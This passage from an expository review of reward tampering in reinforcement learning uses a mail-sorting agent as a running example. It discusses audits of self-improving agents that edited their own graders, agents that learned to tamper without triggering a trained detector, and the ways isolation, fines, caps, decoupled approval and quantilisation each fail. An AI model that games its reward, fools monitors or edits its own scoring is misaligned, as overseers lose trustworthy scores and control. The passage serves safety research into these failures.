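Luna misses about a quarter of the tampering, which by itself would make the true rates higher than the measured ones. But one round of change can contain many edits, and each could set off a false alarm. Suppose a clean round contained three edits as confusing as the planted ones, which were designed to resemble tampering. If Luna judged each edit independently, about 18 percent of such rounds would have at least one false alarm. With ten edits, about 48 percent would. Ordinary edits are probably less confusing, so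 these figures are likely too high. False alarms could still account for most of AFlow's rate, but the rates for ADAS and HyperAgents would be harder to explain that way.

In HyperAgents and DGM, some of the changes Luna flagged in the first ten rounds remained in the final best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. These changes may have raised the scores that decided which versions survived, as H59's false signatures did in EURISKO, or they may have been harmless flaws that arrived with a real improvement. Running the final agents on a test they had never been able to edit would help show which explanation is right, because scores inflated by tampering should drop.

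A system that keeps a version because of a score it wrote for itself comes close to self-stimulation. Keeping the version serves as the update, even though nobody's work has improved. The audit makes it likely that some changes of this kind occur, but the overall rates don't show how many.

### Seeking reward or passing the test

A model that tampers with its grader might be seeking reward, or it might only be trying to pass the test. The two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, because passing the test normally brings the reward.

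The mail sorter's engineers could test whether it wants reward or wants to pass. Suppose they disconnect the total and the policy update but leave a screen that shows PASS or FAIL after each batch, and the sorter knows this. A sorter that wants to pass will fake a PASS as readily as before, but one that wants reward has no reason to. The engineers could then offer it a thousand working calls to `reward_routine`, with no mail to file and nothing on the screen, which only a sorter that wanted reward would have a reason to make.

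A sorter might also have neither aim and fake a PASS because training had strengthened that behaviour, much as the frozen hundred-action learner keeps making its calls. It might then keep faking after the engineers disconnected the reward, which would make it look like a sorter whose aim is to pass.

The argument that a more capable system would protect its supply of reward and resist being switched off applies only if the system wants reward. An agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep collecting reward once the test is over, though it could still do a lot of damage during the test.

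The experiment by Denison and colleagues is the strongest evidence for reward-seeking here. Their models generalized from flattery to editing reward code, which a habit of using one trick can't explain. But the models may have learned to change whatever determines the score, which would also help a model whose only goal was to pass.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task. This reasonably describes what Denison and colleagues found, but it doesn't favour either reading, since both kinds of agent would pay attention to the evaluator. Wang, Tian and colleagues also expect models to move from superficial tricks to tampering as the pressure to score well increases. The self-grading experiment suggests that access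 matters at least as much as this pressure. Two small models gave themselves inflated rewards within 500 rounds, because they needed only a single number to do it.

METR reported in August 2026 that agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations had apparently been trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An agent could take that interest because it wants reward or because it wants to pass the test. But a high score in an evaluation normally doesn't lead to a training update, and the same is true of the test that Denison and colleagues used. A model that wanted reward and knew this would have had little reason to bother with the scorer, so the behaviour is some evidence that the models were trying to pass the test or acting out of habit.

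This evidence is weaker if the models couldn't tell a test from training, because a reward-seeker would then behave the same way in both. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence on models up to mid-2025 leaned slightly against the models having much awareness of their own situation. That was the least stable judgment in the review, because a more generous scorer would have reversed it, and newer models may well be more aware.

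The self-grading experiment doesn't show whether the models were seeking reward either. A model that wanted high grades for their own sake should have inflated them on every task, even when they had no effect. But the models inflated their grades on film reviews and arithmetic only when the grades were the reward. A reward-seeking model would do this, but REINFORCE would produce the same behavior in a model with no aims.

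Test-passing and habit therefore explain these results with fewer assumptions than reward-seeking does. This fits Turner's argument that training an agent on reward need not make it seek reward. But the results are not strong evidence that no model seeks reward, because none of these experiments offered a model reward without a test attached.

Such an experiment would become harder to interpret with more capable models. Africa and Ting warn that a model might inflate grades that don't affect its reward because it expects them to affect whether people trust or use it. In the mail room, a sorter that thought its engineers were watching the disconnected screen might keep faking a PASS so that they would later put it back to work with its reward switched on. Its behavior would look the same as that of a sorter whose only goal was to pass the test.

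## Ways to block the access and where they fail

The simplest way to stop the mail sorter from calling `reward_routine` is to put the routine somewhere the sorter can't reach. How much this achieves depends on where the code goes:

| Where the reward code runs | What this prevents | What the sorter may still do |
|---|---|---|
| In its own process, under the sorter's user account | overwriting `r` or `total` in memory | edit the file that the process loads |
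| Under a separate user account | editing that file | send the process requests, or exploit a fault in the operating system |
| On a separate computer that accepts only scans | running any command there | send false scans, or the same scan many times |

Engineers can stop the repeated scans by numbering each batch and crediting each number only once. Encrypting the code stops the sorter from reading the routine and learning what it does, but a program can still run code that it can't read.

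When the job involves writing software, separation means the grader can no longer load the sorter's filing program into its own process. It has to run the program in a sealed-off area and judge only the output, which is slower and gives it less information.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) think that many existing systems are already separated well enough that the agent cannot influence its reward. Simulated games usually keep the reward apart from the game world, and robots often work in an area away from the machines that compute their rewards.

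None of this stops the sorter from holding a photograph in front of the scanner, because the separate computer will score a false scan the same way as a true one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the risk is greater when a task requires the agent to handle the things its reward depends on. A robot that stacks boxes has little reason to touch its supervisor, but an assistant that talks to its supervisor all day can hardly avoid influencing the person who rates it.

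Engineers can also train the sorter only on records of mail that clerks filed before the sorter existed, which it can't falsify. But Kumar and colleagues expect that in practice developers would alternate between collecting data, training the agent and putting it to work. The second round of training would then include records that the sorter had a chance to alter.

### A barrier is only as strong as the agent is weak

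Suppose engineers increase the number of actions needed to reach the routine from ten to twenty. A sorter with an even chance of getting each action right would then need about a million attempts on average, instead of 1,024. For a sorter that gets each action right 90 percent of the time, the average would rise only from about three attempts to about eight.

Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reaches a similar conclusion about hiding, encrypting or hardwiring the reward function. He expects this to work for systems less capable than people, and mentions that Lenat protected EURISKO in much the same way. But he warns that the approach might backfire with a superintelligent system, which may be less capable without access to its reward function, may break the security or get someone else to do so, and may try to influence its designers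 once it realises they have restricted it.

The loss of capability seems avoidable, since engineers can give the sorter its own copy of `reward_function` to plan with. The other two reasons are harder to answer, though they assume an agent that wants the reward and is much better at breaking security than people are at building it. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, likewise don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents improve. They prefer to remove the agent's reason to tamper by having it score its plans with its current reward function.

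Yampolskiy doubts that an agent could reliably judge the effects of changing its own reward function. If it were right 99 percent of the time, its chance of making a hundred such decisions without a mistake would be about 37 percent. By this reasoning, a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as someone switched it on. This overstates the problem, because very few of those decisions would be about changing its reward function. An agent could also refuse every change it wasn't sure of, and most of its mistakes would then be harmless refusals.

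The survey also covers a reward function that returns to its original form after a short time. In the mail room, the engineers could reload the reward code from a protected copy every hundred steps. This would undo a lasting edit, but if the sorter could redo the edit in one step, it would still collect false reward on the other 99. Yampolskiy makes the same objection, that an agent could make one temporary edit after another.

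Another idea is to rely on competition to eliminate machines that reward themselves, since they would stagnate while others improved. Yampolskiy thinks this might work for systems up to about human level, but not for a single superintelligence without rivals. It also depends on how the survivors are chosen. H59 thrived under competition because it had faked the score EURISKO used.

### Fines

Engineers could take points away from a sorter they catch calling `reward_routine`. With γ at 0.99 and immediate access, the calls are worth 100 points and filing is worth 9.55, so the expected penalty has to exceed about 90 points to deter the calls. If the engineers have a one-in-ten chance of catching the sorter at once, and it keeps making the calls even when caught, the penalty has to exceed about 905 points.

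A sorter that can only make extra calls can't escape this fine. But one that can edit the reward code can delete the line that subtracts points, or change `return 1` to `return 1000000` and more than make up the loss. The fine is delivered through the reward channel, so it stops working once the sorter controls that channel. Switching the sorter off doesn't have this weakness, because the engineers can cut the power without using the reward channel.

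The penalty for pressing the reset button in *Satisfied, Not Solving* worked on agents that couldn't disguise a press or refuse the penalty. Yampolskiy warns that a more capable system might react defensively and dangerously if someone tried to reduce the points it had already collected.

### Limits on the size of a reward

A cap limits what the sorter can gain by editing the routine to `return 1000000`. If the training program treats every reward above 1 as 1, no edit to the routine can produce more than the unedited routine's maximum. The program must apply the cap somewhere the sorter can't change it.

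A cap on reward can't remove the advantage of certainty. A sorter that averages 0.9 per step by filing still gains an extra 0.1 per step if it instead makes calls that trigger its reward.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested almost exactly this difference. They built a grid of 25 squares in which no reward could exceed 1. One square was truly worth 0.9 at every step, another displayed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and the rest were worth 0.1. A simple learner that explored on a tenth of its steps spent nearly all its time on the false square. After a million steps, its average displayed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.009. Adding three more good squares made almost no difference. An advantage of 0.1 in displayed reward was therefore enough to draw the learner to the false square, at least when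 it could walk there and stay.

A stricter proposal is to build an agent that treats every reward other than exactly 1 as 0, so it would gain nothing from giving itself a huge number. This rule has to be part of how the agent chooses its actions, since an agent that controls its reward code could remove a rule written there. The agent would take over its reward code only if that made a reward of 1 more likely, so its designers would have to make doing the assigned task a more reliable way to get that reward.

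Suppose the sorter gets a single reward, which is 0 if it misfiles the mail or its engineers accuse it of cheating, and 1 otherwise. When it works honestly, it files correctly 95 percent of the time, and the engineers wrongly accuse it 2 percent of the time. When it cheats, they catch it 20 percent of the time. Honest work earns the reward with probability 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93 and cheating with probability 0.80, so the sorter files the mail.

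To protect the honest sorter from false accusations, the engineers might roll a die whenever they suspect cheating and punish only on a six. Honest work then earns the reward about 94.7 percent of the time and cheating about 96.7 percent, so the sorter cheats. The die protects a cheating sorter more than an honest one because a cheating sorter is suspected more often.

The rest of the proposal depends on good detection. A very fast agent could take over its reward before anyone could react, so the engineers would need an automatic detector, which the agent might learn to fool.

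### A detector that the agent learned to avoid

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores each reward physically, as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent receives only a reading of that distance, so it can change the number it receives by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one of the blocks corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one. Kumar and colleagues designed REALab this way because standard simulations give the agent a reward that it can't tamper with.

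In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and collects a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and collected apples worth 1.0 on average. An agent that received its true reward directly, without the blocks, averaged 14.8.

Uesato and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They first tested it on an ordinary agent whose behaviour it hadn't been trained on, and it caught every episode with tampering. When they used it in training, they subtracted points in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability passed 50 percent.

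The agent that trained against the detector ended up tampering in 84 percent of episodes, slightly more than the agent without one. It spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, instead of moving one a long way. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. The detector was accurate on the kind of tampering in its examples, but the penalty trained the agent to find another kind.

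Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers could instead use a detector only to decide whether to release a system. The agent then gets no practice at fooling it. But developers can't release a finished system if the detector finds something, and they will be tempted to adjust the training and try again, which gives the agent some of that practice.

### Asking about an action that the agent didn't take

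The main proposal in that paper, decoupled approval, changes which action gets the credit when a corrupted score arrives, so nobody has to recognise the tampering.

It starts by replacing reward with approval. Instead of scoring the trays, a supervisor scores a possible action according to how good its long-term consequences would be. The sorter then only has to maximise the next score, so γ is 0. At each step:

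1. The policy picks an action, and the sorter carries it out.
2. The same policy independently picks a second action, called the query, which the sorter doesn't carry out.
3. The supervisor scores the query.
4. The score reaches the sorter, altered by any tampering that the first action caused.
5. The update makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the score.

Suppose the sorter can either file a batch, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to the score received at that step. The sorter is currently equally likely to do either.

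In ordinary training, the score always concerns the action that the sorter took. Filing brings 1 and tampering brings 0 + 10 = 10. The average is 5.5, so REINFORCE strengthens tampering by 4.5 and weakens filing by the same amount. With a separate query, there are four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Query | Score that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| File | File | 1 |
| File | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | File | 11 |
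| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

The average is still 5.5, but queries about filing now bring 6 on average and queries about tampering bring 5. Filing's 1-point lead is the supervisor's real preference, because the extra 10 points went to both queries equally.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the query. Write δ(k) for the supervisor's honest score of query *k*, c for the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) for the change to the policy that makes *k* more likely. Because the sorter picks its action and its query independently, the average update splits in two:

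E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is 0, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. The update is therefore the same as it would have been with untampered scores.

This is only true on average. When the sorter tampers and the query is about tampering, that update still strengthens tampering. If tampering added 1,000 points instead of 10, individual updates would vary far more, and the sorter would need many more of them to learn anything.

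The results in the apple task were close to what the theory predicts:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return in apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
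| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, unlike policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. The agent in the bottom row had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6 percent was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient was no worse.

Most of the improvement came from approval, not the separate query. An agent that maximises only the next score won't cross the room to reach a block. Uesato and colleagues found that the agents without a separate query gathered apples normally but threw a block if they came across one. Such an agent is safe only while tampering takes many steps to set up. A sorter with a command line may be able to run a whole script in one action, in which case the separate query matters much more.

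The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so its scores were good. A human supervisor could tire and would have to judge actions without seeing their results. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, so a person would have to answer a lot of questions. The paper's results for each method are averages of two training runs.

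The assumption that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query is also strong. Uesato and colleagues accept that it would often fail outside the experiments and single out "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only for queries about themselves. Suppose the sorter's tampering adds 10 points to queries about tampering and nothing to queries about filing. If it tampers half the time, queries about tampering score 5 on average and queries about filing score 1, so training makes the sorter tamper more.

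The outcome depends on how often the sorter already tampers. With probability *p* of tampering at each step, queries about it average 10*p*, which is below 1 if *p* is below 10 percent. If the tampering added 1,000 points, *p* would have to be below 0.1 percent. A sorter that starts below the threshold should come to tamper even less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this protects their agents in REALab, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold, but they leave the proof to later work.

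Decoupled approval also assumes that one score arrives at each step and that the sorter can't choose the query. A sorter that could run the update itself, with a query and score it chose, could still reward itself. The method therefore has to be combined with separation, which blocks direct calls to the update but lets false inputs through. Decoupling removes much of the gain from those inputs.

### If any reward may be false

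Every measure so far relies on some part of the feedback being trustworthy. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent needs such an assumption. In their model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent sees. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

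Suppose the sorter can arrange letters by town or by street, and sees a reward of 1 for towns and 0 for streets. In one possible world, the scanner works and the engineers want the letters arranged by town. In another, the engineers want them arranged by street, and a faulty scanner reverses every reward. The sorter sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Each step earns a true reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so over *t* steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*.

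If it always sorts by town, its regret is 0 in the first world and *t* in the second. If it tosses a coin each time, its regret is *t*/2 in both. No method can guarantee a regret below *t*/2, and no method's regret can exceed *t*.

The general proof uses the same trick. For every world, there is another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same things. If all such worlds are possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

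The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the engineers know that their scanner doesn't reverse every reward. Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising. It shows that someone has to supply information about which rewards to trust, because the agent can't get it from the rewards.

A second theorem is more troubling, because it allows only two false rewards. It concerns an agent designed to pursue the true reward and treat the reward it sees as evidence, much like the design that Everitt and Hutter proposed a year earlier. Although the agent can move freely between situations and many of them are good, Everitt and colleagues construct cases with *n* doubtful situations in which its average regret approaches 1 − 1/*n* per step, or 0.99 out of a possible 1 when *n* is 100.

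The agent fails because it can't tell which two situations give false rewards. After exploring them all, it picks the one that seems best on the evidence, which may be one of those two. Wanting the true reward doesn't help without reliable data, since each situation gives evidence only about itself. The theorem doesn't apply if the designers know exactly how the reward they send relates to the true reward.

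### Second opinions

An agent can do much better if it can learn about a situation while it is somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can recover every true reward if, for each situation, it can get reports either from a place that the designers know to be safe or from more than 2*q* places, when at most *q* places give false reports. In the second case, the true reports always outnumber the false ones.

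The mail room could have three scanners that each photograph every rack. If the sorter can cover only one lens, the other two scanners still give correct readings, which form a majority. If it can cover two, the false readings can outnumber the correct one, and the engineers would need five scanners to keep a correct majority.

A careful human inspection back in the laboratory would count as a safe place. Stories about what people value could provide many separate reports, since they can describe situations far from the agent's own. Watching a person work is less useful for this, because the agent mainly learns about situations close to its own. Ordinary reward provides no second report to check the first against.

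The proof guarantees that the agent will succeed, but not quickly. It has the agent wander at random until it has collected every report, and its time limit for a grid of 25 squares with five actions is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A sensible agent would take far less time. More seriously, the theorem assumes that the false reports are fixed, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption. For example, three scanners are no better than one if all their images pass through a single computer where the sorter can edit them.

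### Choosing at random among good options

If second opinions aren't available, an agent can limit its losses through quantilisation. It picks at random from all the situations whose displayed reward is above some threshold, rather than always taking the one with the highest. If false rewards are rare and good situations are common, it will probably pick one whose displayed reward is accurate.

In an environment where the agent can stay wherever it likes and good situations are plentiful, Everitt and colleagues show that the best threshold keeps the average regret per step below

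1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

where *n* is the number of situations and *q* is the largest number that may be false. If one in a thousand is false, the limit is about 0.06. If one in 25 is false, it is 0.36.

They tried this on the grid with the false square. With four good squares, the random chooser's true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, while the ordinary learner got about 0.009. With only one good square, the random chooser averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

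Those last figures are odd because all three thresholds allow the same two squares, the good one and the false one, and an even choice between them would average 0.45. Something other than the rule must have affected these runs, so the experiment supports the method when good options are common but provides little evidence about the harder case.

Quantilisation works well only if the reward is capped. If the sorter can give itself a million points while honest filing gives 1, a threshold near the top would leave only tampering to choose from. The engineers would have to set the threshold low enough to admit ordinary work, and the sorter would then give up nearly all the reward it could get. Everitt and colleagues accept this loss and expect the true reward often to be higher as a result. They also think tampering may require such deliberate sequences of actions that a random choice would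 rarely hit on it.

That depends on which plans the sorter is choosing between. There may be thousands of commands that end in a call to `reward_routine` and only a few good ways to file a batch. A random choice among high-scoring plans would then usually pick a call. The general version of the method deals with this by requiring the plans to get their reward from different places, so that all the ways to reach one false reward count as a single option. The agent must first estimate the value of every fixed policy it could follow and work out where each one's reward comes from. Everitt and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for practical use and leave the search for a workable approximation to others.
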